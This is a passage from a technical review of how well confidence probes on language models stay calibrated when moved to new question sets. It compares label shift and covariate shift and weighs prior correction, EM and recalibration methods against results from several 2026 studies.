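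On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 72% of the time. The ECE of their stated confidence was 0.328 for the small model and 0.206 for the large one. After distribution alignment at 41% accuracy, the large model's ECE was 0.400, so the small model had the lower ECE.

This reversal doesn't establish that the small model is better calibrated. Distribution alignment simulates a label shift without adjusting the scores, so it makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. For example, it would raise the two-score probe's ECE from 0 to 0.171. Instance alignment can also distort calibration. Suppose two models each have a 0.6 chance of getting any question right, independently of each other, and both report 0.6. Among the questions that both get right or both get wrong, they will be right on 69%, so both will look underconfident. These two methods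 are better suited to comparing how confident models are when they are right and when they are wrong.

When researchers compare confidence methods on the same answers, accuracy is equal and needs no adjustment. Adjustment matters when the methods are scored on different answers, which can happen when a separate prompt asks for both an answer and a stated confidence. Even with identical answers, ECE can favour whichever method stays closest to the base rate, so the comparison should also include resolution or AUROC.

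The way researchers match accuracy can change the result. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and in African languages. The probability a model gave to its chosen option had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Deleting right English answers at random until accuracy matched would leave this gap unchanged on average, because random deletion is a pure label shift. Matching accuracy by keeping only the hardest English questions almost closed the gap.

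Harder questions therefore changed how right or wrong answers were scored, which can't happen under label shift. Grimbly studied option probabilities, so probe scores might behave differently, but the result is a reason not to treat a fall in accuracy as only a change in the proportions of right and wrong answers.

### The cost to a decision rule

The earlier rule was to answer only at a score of 0.8 or more, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4. After a label shift that lowers accuracy from 70% to 30%, an answer that scores exactly 0.8 has a 0.42 probability of being correct, so giving it loses 1.9 points on average.

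The table shows the results for the probe with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on 1,000 questions.

| Case | Answers given | Right | Points, original scores | Points, after prior correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source questions, 70% right | 750 | 675 | 375 | – |
| Label shift to 30% | 464 | 289 | −411 | 0 |
| Covariate shift to 30% | 250 | 225 | 125 | 0 |

After prior correction, no score reaches 0.8, so the rule rejects every answer. Rejecting them all avoids a loss of 411 points under label shift but gives up a gain of 125 points under covariate shift.

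Calibrated scores don't help much if they rank answers poorly. Grimbly calculated that a model could answer only 7.6% of African-language questions, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its English error rate. Recalibrating each language separately lowered ECE but left this share unchanged, because it kept the answers in the same order.

### Averaging over plausible base rates

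A test at one accuracy may be a poor guide if the probe will meet several. Flores and colleagues propose a score for medical models that averages a decision rule's results over a range of base rates. Its logic can be set out in four steps:

1. Choose the lowest and highest plausible base rates.
2. For each base rate in between, apply prior correction to the scores and reweight the test cases to match.
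3. Calculate the average payoff of the decision rule at that base rate.
4. Average these payoffs, giving equal weight to equal steps in log-odds.

In practice, a log score with upper and lower limits on the predictions gives the same average in a single formula. The steps are equal in log-odds, so the midpoint of a range from 6.6% to 70% is 29%, not the arithmetic midpoint of 38%.

Across accuracies from 30% to 70%, the two-score probe and the rule above gain an average of 0.092 points per question with prior correction and lose an average of 0.018 without it. The corrected rule accepts answers scored 0.9 only where accuracy is above 51%, which is where giving those answers gains points on average.

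This method assumes label shift and that whoever uses the scores will know the base rate and correct for it. For a correctness probe, it would therefore measure what the scores could achieve after a successful correction. It has the advantage of expressing miscalibration and weak separation in the same unit. Flores and colleagues used it to study predictions of death in hospital. The predictions separated outcomes better for African American patients than for white patients, but they were badly miscalibrated for African American patients. The sample was too small for general conclusions.

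### Separating an intercept error from the rest

With some graded target answers, researchers can measure how much of the miscalibration is a constant shift in log-odds. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives two logistic regressions for this purpose:

log-odds of a right answer = α + log-odds of the score

log-odds of a right answer = α′ + β × log-odds of the score

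The first fixes the slope at 1, so α captures only a constant shift and is 0 for calibrated scores. The second also estimates the slope β. According to *Calibration*, a guide to checking medical prediction models, scores are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too moderate if it is above 1.

For a probe that was calibrated on its source questions, a label shift that lowers the share of correct answers from 70% to 30% gives an intercept of α = −1.695 and a slope of β = 1. A covariate shift gives α = 0 and β = 1, provided the probe's score is the correct probability for each activation. A value of α between these two suggests a mixture of both shifts. If β is far from 1, adding a constant to the log-odds cannot fully correct the scores.

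Researchers can measure the intercept error by adding α to every log-odds and recalculating the Brier score. In the label-shift example, the Brier score falls from 0.159 to 0.120, and reliability falls to zero. If reliability stayed well above zero, the remaining error would have to come from the slope or a more irregular distortion. The probe's mean score is less informative here, because fitting α makes it equal accuracy on the graded answers whatever the cause of the error.

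*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends reporting the intercept error and the slope with confidence intervals, ideally for important subgroups as well. Estimating the intercept doesn't require many graded answers. Its standard error is roughly 1/√(n × v), where n is the number of graded answers, v is the average of p(1 − p) across them, and p is each answer's true probability of being correct. In the label-shift example v is 0.12, so 100 graded answers give a standard error of 0.29, which is small enough to distinguish an intercept of −1.695 from zero.

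## What happened when probes were moved to new question sets

Several research groups have applied a probe to questions unlike its training data and graded the new answers. Their results can be compared with the errors that label shift and covariate shift would produce.

### An early test

In the best-known early test, Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier on TriviaQA and applied it to arithmetic, Python programming and Lambada, a story-completion task. The classifier was quite good at telling which of the new questions the model could answer, but its probabilities tended to be poorly calibrated. They describe the training as finetuning, which normally changes the language model's own weights, so the result may not carry over directly to probes on a frozen model.

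Poor calibration alone doesn't show which kind of shift occurred. Although the classifier was trained on questions alone, its scores did rise when added material made a correct answer more likely, such as a relevant document with a trivia question or a helpful hint with a mathematical word problem.

### One trivia probe on five question sets

Xi and colleagues give much more detailed figures. They used only TriviaQA to choose the layer and penalty of their probe for Qwen3-14B, then applied the probe unchanged to EntityQuestions, NQ-open (questions that people typed into Google) and SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions that the model mostly gets wrong). Each of these tests used 1,000 questions with ten answers per question. They also tried the probe on MATH-500, which has 500 mathematics problems. The table includes the model's stated confidence for comparison.

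| Question set | Accuracy | Probe ECE | Probe AUROC | Probe Brier score | Stated confidence ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (source) | 72.9% | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.081 | 0.178 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.014 | 0.913 | 0.097 | 0.529 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.078 | 0.826 | 0.177 | 0.436 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.075 | 0.704 | 0.076 | 0.661 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 0.398 | 0.864 | 0.236 | 0.045 |

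The size of the change in accuracy didn't predict how much calibration worsened. Accuracy fell by 46 percentage points on EntityQuestions, but the probe stayed as well calibrated as on its source questions. Accuracy fell by only 29 points on NQ-open, but ECE was five times as high.

The result on SimpleQA is worse than its ECE suggests. Giving every answer a score of 0.066 would have produced a Brier score of 0.062, better than the probe's 0.076. The errors were also uneven. If every score had been off by 0.075, the reliability term of the Brier score would be about 0.006, but Xi and colleagues report 0.019. A minority of answers therefore had much larger errors, probably wrong answers with high scores.

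### Do the figures fit label shift?

Xi and colleagues didn't test for label shift, but their published figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. On TriviaQA the variance of the grades is 0.729 × 0.271 = 0.198, so a Brier score of 0.081 implies a discrimination slope of 1 − 0.081/0.198, or about 0.59. Under label shift, the mean score should therefore move by about 59% of any change in accuracy, leaving a gap between the two equal to the other 41%.

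ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean score and accuracy, so the observed ECE limits where the mean score can be.

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean score predicted by label shift | Predicted gap | Observed ECE | Mean scores that fit the observed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.25 to 0.28 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.078 | 0.36 to 0.52 |
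| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.066 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.075 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| MATH-500 | 0.944 | 0.86 | −0.09 | 0.398 | 0.55 to 0.66 |

The prediction fails on all four sets. On EntityQuestions, the mean score fell at least 97% as much as accuracy did, close to the 100% expected under covariate shift. The figure was at least 89% on SimpleQA and at least 73% on NQ-open. The NQ-open result is the least certain, because the 95% interval for its ECE reaches 0.095 and the predicted value of 0.12 also has some sampling error. The fall in AUROC is further evidence against label shift, which would have left AUROC at about 0.948.

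Prior correction would have made calibration much worse on EntityQuestions. The original scores were almost perfectly calibrated, but correcting them using the exact true accuracy would have subtracted 2.0 from every log-odds, turning a score of 0.90 into 0.55.

Pure covariate shift fits EntityQuestions, but it can fully explain NQ-open or SimpleQA only if the probe was already wrong about particular kinds of activation. There is some evidence that it was. Xi and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the same activations. Its Brier score on TriviaQA was almost identical, at 0.082, so under label shift, both probes should have nearly the same gap. Yet its ECE on NQ-open was 0.039, half that of the linear probe. The neural network was not consistently better across models and question sets, so this result is a stronger reason to doubt the linear probe's fit on NQ-open than to prefer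 nonlinear probes in general.

The same change in accuracy can affect another confidence signal differently. Xi and colleagues recalibrated the model's stated confidence on TriviaQA with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from score to probability. This lowered its ECE there to 0.013, with a Brier score of 0.128. The implied discrimination slope is about 0.35, and label shift would predict gaps of roughly 0.30 on EntityQuestions (observed ECE 0.267), 0.19 on NQ-open (observed 0.245) and 0.43 on SimpleQA (observed 0.310).

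On EntityQuestions, the recalibrated stated confidence had about the error that label shift predicts, while the probe had almost none. The two signals cover slightly different answers because the model didn't always state a readable confidence, but whether a fall in accuracy looks like label shift still seems to depend on the signal as well as on the questions. The increase in difficulty showed up in the model's activations but barely in its stated confidence.

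### Lower scores on easier questions

Accuracy was 21.5 percentage points higher on MATH-500 than on TriviaQA, but the probe's mean score fell by about 7 points or more, from about 0.73 to 0.66 or lower. The limit of 0.66 follows from the ECE on MATH-500. Only 5.6% of the answers there were wrong, so scores that were too high can account for at most 0.056 of the ECE. Scores that were too low must account for the remaining 0.342 or more, so the mean score was at least 0.286 below accuracy.

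Xi and colleagues attribute the failure to the base rate, writing that the probe's probability scale was fitted at an accuracy of 0.73 and doesn't transfer to an accuracy of 0.94. A change in base rate alone can't produce this pattern. Under label shift, the mean score would have risen to about 0.86 and the average shortfall would have been 9 points, but the observed shortfall was at least 29 points.

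The scores of right answers must have changed too. On TriviaQA, a slope of 0.59 implies that right answers scored about 0.89 on average. On MATH-500, their average can't have been above 0.70, even if every wrong answer scored zero. Right answers to mathematics problems therefore have different activations from right answers to trivia questions, at least along the probe's direction, a difference that label shift rules out.

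One plausible explanation is that the trivia probe partly detects whether the model has recalled a familiar fact. A model that works out an answer step by step may not produce that signal, even when the answer is certain. If the missing signal lowered the probe's log-odds by a similar amount for right and wrong answers, the probe would still rank the answers in about the same order, which fits the AUROC of 0.864. Xi and colleagues don't test this explanation.

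Prior correction might well reduce the error on MATH-500 anyway. It would add about 1.84 to the log-odds of every score, raising a score of 0.60 to 0.90. This would compensate for a drop in the scores that had some other cause, so a lower ECE after the correction would not be evidence for the base-rate explanation.

The MATH-500 figures cover only the 70% of answers for which the model wrote its confidence in a readable format. Xi and colleagues point out that accuracy on this set is so high that a model that is nearly always confident will look calibrated. The low ECE of the stated confidence, 0.045, is therefore not evidence of good judgement.

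### Recognising familiar questions

The probe's scores probably followed accuracy so closely on EntityQuestions because the probe mainly recognises which questions the model can answer. Xi and colleagues measured AUROC separately for each question's answers, using questions with at least one right and one wrong answer among the ten. The table compares the results with ordinary AUROC for Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, a smaller reasoning model.

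| Question set | Qwen, all answers | Qwen, same question | Ministral, all answers | Ministral, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| NQ-open | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Within a question, how often an answer appeared among the ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the probe did. On Qwen, the pooled AUROC was 0.637 for answer frequency and 0.650 for the probe. On Ministral, it was 0.669 for answer frequency and 0.637 for the probe. In a separate test with 32 answers per TriviaQA question, the answer with the highest probe score was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of questions.

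The probe can be weak at ranking answers to the same question and still be well calibrated on EntityQuestions if that set differs from TriviaQA mainly in having more questions that Qwen can't answer, since the probe learned on TriviaQA to score such questions low. Scores there varied widely. When Xi and colleagues divided the questions into ten equal groups by probe score, the average score ranged from 0.013 in the lowest group to 0.897 in the highest.

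This mechanism fails when a question is familiar but the model has learned the wrong answer. Xi and colleagues fitted another probe to Qwen's answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and presented each test question with its options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer in all four, the probe's average score was still 0.67.

### Equally good source probes can transfer differently

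Ministral-3-8B followed the same pattern as Qwen. Its trivia probe had an ECE of 0.023 on TriviaQA, where accuracy was 66.4%. The ECE was 0.043 on EntityQuestions (20.7% accuracy) and 0.106 on NQ-open (37.0%). On SimpleQA (6.1%), an earlier version of the probe, which read a neighbouring layer, had an ECE of 0.146. The source Brier score of 0.105 implies a discrimination slope of about 0.53, so label shift would predict gaps of 0.21 on EntityQuestions, 0.14 on NQ-open and 0.28 on SimpleQA. All three are larger than the observed errors, although the margin on NQ-open is again fairly small.

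The choice of probe made a large difference on the new questions. For each model, Xi and colleagues took the 40 probes whose Brier scores on TriviaQA validation data were within 0.005 of the best. These probes differed in layer, penalty strength and which of two activation vectors they used as input. The table gives the highest ECE among those 40 on each new set.

| Question set | Qwen, chosen probe | Qwen, worst of 40 | Ministral, worst of 40 |
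|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 0.014 | 0.079 | 0.093 |
| NQ-open | 0.078 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.075 | 0.132 | 0.217 |

A Brier difference of 0.005 changes the discrimination slope by only about 0.025, so under label shift the gaps for these probes would be within about 2 percentage points of one another. Most of the variation must therefore come from how each probe responds to the new activations. Given that variation, the ECE of 0.014 on EntityQuestions is a favourable result that another equally good trivia probe might not match. Even the worst probe for Qwen had an ECE well below the 0.19 that label shift predicts there. On NQ-open, the worst probe's ECE of 0.164 exceeds the predicted gap of 0.12, so the case against label shift on that set depends partly on which probe is used.

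### Poor calibration at a fixed base rate

Probes can be poorly calibrated even when the base rate of correct answers doesn't change. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, kept the base rate at 50% throughout. They took 500 questions from the medical exam set MedQA and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinical note and informal internet writing. The researchers then asked four small language models whether each answer was medically correct and fitted logistic probes to the activations at the end of the prompt. These probes judged supplied answers rather than the models' own.

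The probes were trained on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested on the other 100 in all four styles. Across the 16 combinations of model and style, the mean ECE was 0.341. On the full held-out set, ECE was never below 0.19, even in textbook style. Prior correction would have changed nothing, because the source and target base rates were the same.

The most likely cause is that each probe was trained on only 800 statements. A probe can separate so few almost perfectly, which would make its scores too extreme. Xi and colleagues had over ten times as many examples and chose a stronger penalty for Qwen by testing many values. A penalty chosen on held-out data might therefore have prevented much of the error in the medical probes.

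Mishra and colleagues recalibrated the probes on half of the held-out statements and tested them on the rest. Platt scaling lowered the mean ECE to 0.135, and isotonic regression to 0.234. Both figures overstate the miscalibration, because with about 100 test statements spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of around 0.1 by chance. Xi and colleagues saw a smaller version of the same effect. Their probe had an ECE of 0.015 on 10,000 TriviaQA answers, but between 0.028 and 0.053 on random samples of 500.

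The scores also shifted between writing styles. For one model, the threshold that best separated right from wrong statements ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the styles. That threshold gives the two kinds of error equal weight and doesn't depend on the base rate, so the distributions of scores for right and wrong statements must have moved.

Mishra and colleagues measured calibration only within MedQA, but they report AUROC on other medical exams, also with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. AUROC was 0.12 lower on the medical questions in MMLU than on textbook-style MedQA, and 0.21 lower on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in MedQA's format barely changed AUROC, which went from 0.561 to 0.559. The researchers suspect the drop comes from how exam writers construct wrong answers, though they reached this conclusion by eliminating other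 explanations. If they are right, a new question set can change what wrong answers look like without changing how common they are.

### News forecasts and harder mathematics

A probe can also remain fairly well calibrated on one outside source and not on another. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. The paper's main probe summarises how activations vary together during the model's reasoning. The table compares this probe with the model's stated confidence on the main test questions and on questions from two news outlets.

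| Questions | Probe ECE | Stated confidence ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

The model answered about 37% of the main test questions correctly. Testing for label shift would also require its accuracy on each outside source. An ECE of 0.140 doesn't show whether the scores were too high or too low, so it could come from a fall in accuracy, a rise in accuracy or something else.

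The new question sets differed in their prompts as well as their subject. Most of the main questions came with retrieved news articles, but some of the outside questions had none. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time otherwise. Leaving the articles out changes both the model's chance of answering correctly and the text that produces the activations, so the effect of the new source can't be separated from the effect of the missing articles.

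The same researchers fitted probes to answers on MATH, a large set of competition problems, and tested them on harder problems from the AIME and AMC contests. The probe for the original Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.083. The probe for a version trained to state calibrated confidence ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929, but was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.143.

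Both errors are far smaller than the trivia probe's error of 0.398 on MATH-500. The studies differ in model, number of bins and the tokens their probes use, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it fits the idea that moving from recall to calculation harms a probe's calibration more than moving to harder questions of a similar kind.

### Code in another programming language

With programming problems, researchers can make a more controlled change by keeping the problem and switching only the language. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models solve the same problems in Python, Java and C++, then ran tests on the solutions. In one of their evaluation sets, 41.7% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's solutions passed in Python, 37.5% in Java and 24.0% in C++. For gpt-oss-20b, 76.8% passed in Python, 59.8% in Java and 68.4% in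 C++.

The paper reports AUROC but not ECE or Brier scores, so its results don't show how well calibrated the probes were. The training set had 512 passing and 512 failing solutions, which gives the probes an implicit prior near 50%. Without correction, even a probe trained on C++ would therefore probably give scores that are too high for Qwen3-Coder's C++ solutions.

When Campos and colleagues moved a probe to another language, its average AUROC fell from 0.878 to 0.790 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.859 to 0.693 for gpt-oss. A change in the pass rate alone would not lower AUROC, so the activations of passing or failing solutions must have changed too. They also asked each model whether a solution was correct and measured the probability it gave to "Yes". The AUROC of that probability hardly changed, going from 0.759 to 0.755 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.696 to 0.691 for gpt-oss.

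Here too, the probes mainly detected hard problems. In the new languages, AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem was only 0.58 to 0.64 across all the methods tested. For Qwen3-Coder within the training language, a probe that read only the problem, before the model had written any code, reached an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.886 for the probe that read a finished solution and a question about its correctness.

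### What a new question set changes besides accuracy

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the base rate, because a new question set can also change the subject, wording, answer length and kind of reasoning, all of which can affect activations. Grading rules can change the mix of answers too. Xi and colleagues count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and a probe that reads the end of the model's reasoning could easily detect that the model is about to abstain. If abstentions are more common on obscure questions, they would lower the probe's mean score along with accuracy. The probe would then stay calibrated partly by recognising abstentions, which is less useful than recognising mistakes the model doesn't flag.

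From published summaries, the calculations above can only set limits on the mean scores. The stricter test for label shift requires separate mean scores for right and wrong answers, which anyone with the graded scores can compute.

Researchers could also use the saved scores to isolate the effect of the base rate, by deleting correct TriviaQA answers at random until accuracy matched the 26.7% on EntityQuestions. The Qwen probe should then have an ECE of about 0.19. Its observed ECE on EntityQuestions was 0.014, and the difference would measure how much the change in questions offset the error expected from the change in base rate alone.

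## Trials of corrections on real shifts

Five studies from 2026 applied corrections to natural shifts and checked the results against labels. Only one used answer-correctness probes. The others studied related classifiers, so their numbers are weaker evidence about probes, though base rates affect scores in the same way for any classifier that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

### An English probe in nine other languages

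The closest test comes from Paganelli and colleagues, who used real correctness probes and changed only the language of the questions. They machine-translated 3,000 English problems from the MATH dataset into nine languages and sampled five answers to each version from eight model configurations. Their probe reads the last token of the prompt. It is a linear regression fitted to the share of the five answers that are right, with outputs limited to between 0 and 1. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 71.6% in English, 63.0% in Chinese, 32.2% in Telugu and 14.5% in Swahili.

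The table shows how three probes for Qwen3-4B performed, averaged over the nine languages other than English.

| Training data | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 problems in English | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.213 |
| 210 problems in each of ten languages | 0.741 | 0.043 | 0.190 |
| 2,100 problems in the test language | 0.758 | 0.031 | 0.183 |

The English probe ranked problems nearly as well as a probe trained in the test language, but its ECE was four times as high. The error was still smaller than label shift would produce. Accuracy averaged 50% in the nine languages, 21 percentage points below English. The Brier scores of the same-language probes imply a discrimination slope of about 0.2. If the English probe has a similar slope in English, label shift would make its scores about 17 points too high on average. Its ECE was 0.125, so the actual gap was at most 12.5 points.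 Pure covariate shift doesn't explain the results either, unless the probe was already wrong for some activations.

Paganelli and colleagues then recalibrated the English probes with Platt scaling. For each model, they fitted one intercept and one slope to pooled graded answers from all nine languages. For Qwen3-4B, ECE fell only from 0.125 to 0.099.

This experiment didn't test a separate correction for each language. Prior correction would subtract 0.39 from the log-odds of a score on a Chinese problem and 2.70 on a Swahili one, whereas a single map must treat both alike. Accuracy in the nine languages differs from their average by a mean of 12 points. A map that gave every language the same mean score would therefore still be off by about 12 points, so the remaining ECE of 0.099 is unsurprising. The validation data included 450 problems per language, enough to fit an intercept for each.

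The single map lowered ECE in seven of the eight configurations. The largest drop was for gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, from 0.189 to 0.061. In the eighth configuration, Qwen3.5-4B, ECE rose from 0.133 to 0.141.

The researchers also used the scores to route each problem to a model, with the rule described earlier that weighs the chance of success against cost. Over ten settings of the cost weight, recalibration closed 26% of the gap in routing performance between the English-trained and multilingual probes (95% interval 10% to 39%). With the cost weight at zero, the router's success rate was 80.8% with the raw English scores, 85.0% after recalibration and 86.6% with the multilingual probes. Always choosing the strongest model gave 85.9%.

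Part of the remaining gap comes from worse ranking, which rescaling cannot fix. To save computation, the router reads only Qwen3-4B's activations and predicts every model's success from them. For gpt-oss-20b with high reasoning effort, the English-trained predictor had an AUROC of 0.545 in the other languages, compared with 0.693 for the multilingual one. For Qwen3-4B itself, the two AUROCs were close, at 0.729 and 0.741, so a correction for each language might recover most of the calibration lost in predicting that model's success.

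### Training on several domains at once

The multilingual probe was trained on the same number of problems as the English one, but its ECE was 38% to 69% lower, depending on the model. A likely reason is that the activations encode which language a problem is in. A linear probe could then learn to score all Swahili problems lower, which amounts to a separate intercept for each language. Paganelli and colleagues don't test this explanation.

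The training set included graded answers in every test language, so the improvement isn't evidence of transfer to a new domain. The paper doesn't report how the multilingual probe would do in an eleventh language.

An older method uses labelled data from many domains to learn the correction. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, trained a separate language model to read 20 unlabelled questions and predict how to adjust the main model's confidence for questions of that kind. It outputs a curve that gives, for each of ten confidence levels, the share of answers above that level that are correct. To train it, they built 20,000 artificial mixtures of subjects, such as 80% biology and 20% history, and calculated the true curve for each from graded answers. For PaLM2-Large on MMLU, calibration error was 16% lower than with temperature scaling.

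This method needs no labels from the new questions and doesn't assume label shift, because it learns from graded examples how confidence relates to accuracy in each subject. But the MMLU test mixtures combined the same 57 subjects as the training mixtures. In a test on XNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers held out ten domains entirely and report that the method worked well on them. The method adjusted the probability the language model gave to its chosen option, which differs from a probe's score. A version for correctness probes would need graded answers from many domains, and its success would depend on whether a few questions are enough to recognise the domain.

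### Correcting with the true base rate

In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) applied prior correction with the exact target base rate. The study covers runs of ten coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Each agent is a language model that works through a software task in many steps. Two classifiers built from decision trees take as input the text of the agent's actions and feedback so far. One estimates the probability that the run will succeed, the other that it will fail, and the run stops when either score reaches 0.95. For each agent, Cao trained the classifiers on the other nine.

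This setting is very different from a correctness probe. The classifiers don't use activations, they predict whether a whole run succeeds, and the shift comes from a new model on familiar tasks.

Correcting with the true base rate lowered the pooled gap between mean score and observed frequency from 0.106 to 0.042 for failure predictions, but only from 0.019 to 0.017 for success predictions. The published counts show that a single agent accounts for nearly all of the first improvement. Gemini 3 Pro has a recorded success rate of 100%, so all 25 of its failure predictions were wrong, with an average score of 0.958. Correcting for a failure rate of zero sets those scores to zero. The pooled gap for the other 332 failure predictions was 0.042 before any correction.

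Three large errors remained for individual agents.

| Agent and prediction | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, success | 0.186 | 0.142 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, failure | 0.115 | 0.111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, failure | 0.111 | 0.105 |

The failure scores for Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 0.96 at the stopping point, and about 85% of those predictions were right. Closing that gap requires subtracting about 1.4 from the log-odds. A prior correction of that size would correspond to a fall in the failure rate from 30% to about 9%. The real difference in failure rates between this agent and the others was evidently much too small to explain the gap.

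The errors for GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 persisted when Cao retrained the classifiers, leaving out a second agent as well. Results on a second benchmark were inconclusive. The classifiers never predicted success for GPT-5 mini there, and the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.062, with an interval that included zero.

The study measured all of these gaps at the moment a score first crossed 0.95. A classifier that is calibrated on average over all steps can still be overconfident at such moments, because the rule selects scores that happen to be unusually high. The study is therefore weak evidence about how prior correction would work over a probe's full range of scores.

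Öhman and Koufakou (2026) made a broader comparison in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, using classifiers that detect emotions in text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, separately on three datasets: Reddit comments, film subtitles and other social media posts. Each classifier gives a separate probability for anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Applying each one to the other two datasets gives 30 combinations of emotion, training dataset and test dataset. Like a logistic probe's scores, the classifiers' scores are sigmoid outputs fitted to yes-or-no labels, though these labels record annotators' judgements of emotion in human-written text rather than whether answers are correct.

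In part of the experiment, three classifiers with a shared encoder scored identical texts, so their scores could differ only because of their training data. Of 2,765 social media posts, the classifier trained on such posts labelled 71% as fearful and the one trained on Reddit comments labelled 8%, although they ranked the posts similarly. Over all 30 comparisons, the scores of two classifiers differed by 0.193 on average. Shifting the log-odds by the difference between their training base rates halved this to 0.096. The source base rate therefore seems to have had a large effect on the scores of real classifiers.

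The next table compares corrections against labels in the new dataset. Excess Brier score is the transferred classifier's Brier score minus that of a classifier trained on the new dataset, after both receive the same kind of correction.

| Correction | Information needed from the new dataset | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.112 |
| Prior correction with known base rates | Base rate | 0.055 |
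| EM | Unlabelled texts | 0.122 |
| Recalibration on source labels, then EM | Unlabelled texts | 0.125 |
| Fitted intercept | Labelled texts | 0.031 |
| Platt scaling | Labelled texts | 0.029 |
| Isotonic regression | Labelled texts | 0.023 |

The known base rates came from the training labels of each dataset, so they may differ slightly from those of the test texts. Prior correction with these rates improved 28 of the 30 combinations, even though label shift clearly didn't hold. The classifier trained on Reddit comments had an average AUROC of 0.95 on its own test set, but only 0.77 on the social media posts and 0.75 on the subtitles. Öhman and Koufakou attribute 0.088 of the initial 0.112 to miscalibration and 0.024 to worse separation of positive and negative texts. No correction that preserves the order of the scores can remove the 0.024.

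### Matching the mean score to a known base rate

Fitting an intercept on target labels removed much more of the error than prior correction did. The fitted intercept is the constant that, when added to every log-odds, makes the mean corrected score equal the share of positive labels in the fitting sample. Finding it requires only the scores and the number of positive labels, not which texts have them. If the target base rate is known, a researcher can do without individual labels by choosing the constant that makes the mean corrected score of the unlabelled cases equal that rate.

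Prior correction calculates its constant from the two base rates, assuming that the scores have responded to the change as label shift predicts. Matching the mean takes account of how far the scores have actually moved. In the earlier example, where accuracy falls from 70% to 30%, matching gives a constant of −1.695 under label shift, the same as prior correction. Under covariate shift, the mean score is already 0.30, so the constant is 0 and the scores do not change.

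Xi and colleagues' trivia probe gave well-calibrated scores on EntityQuestions. Prior correction would have ruined that calibration, while adjusting the scores so their mean matched the known accuracy of 26.7% would have left them nearly unchanged.

A fitted intercept is a single constant, so it can't correct a wrong slope. When the classifier trained on film subtitles scored social media posts, the excess Brier score was 0.191 before correction, 0.081 with a fitted intercept and 0.047 with isotonic regression. When the classifier trained on social media posts scored Reddit comments, a fitted intercept lowered the excess Brier score from 0.172 to 0.008, and the more flexible methods didn't improve on that.

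### Why EM can fail where the known rate helps

EM made the emotion scores slightly worse on average. It applies the same correction formula that helped when the base rates were known, so the problem must be in the base rates it estimated. Öhman and Koufakou don't identify the cause, but there are two plausible explanations.

First, annotators may have used different standards, for example on whether mild worry counts as fear. Like a stricter grader, a different standard changes the base rate but not the scores, so a base rate counted from labels reflects the change but EM's estimate does not.

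The second is that positive or negative cases may look different in the new dataset. Suppose the two-score probe from the section on EM is applied to questions that exploit popular misconceptions. The model's accuracy falls from 70% to 30%. Right answers score as before, but the share of wrong answers that get the high score of 0.9 rises from 20% to 60%, so 65% of all answers now get the high score. EM assumes label shift, under which that many high scores would mean that accuracy had risen, so it estimates accuracy at 79%.

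| Method | Mean score when accuracy is 0.30 |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.73 |
| EM | 0.79 |
| Prior correction with the true accuracy | 0.44 |
| Matching the mean to the true accuracy | 0.30 |

EM moves the scores in the wrong direction. Prior correction with the true accuracy moves them in the right direction, but not far enough. Matching the mean corrects the average score but leaves the individual scores wrong. It gives 0.43 and 0.05 where the true chances are 0.36 and 0.20, because the probe separates correct answers from incorrect ones less well than it did on the source questions.

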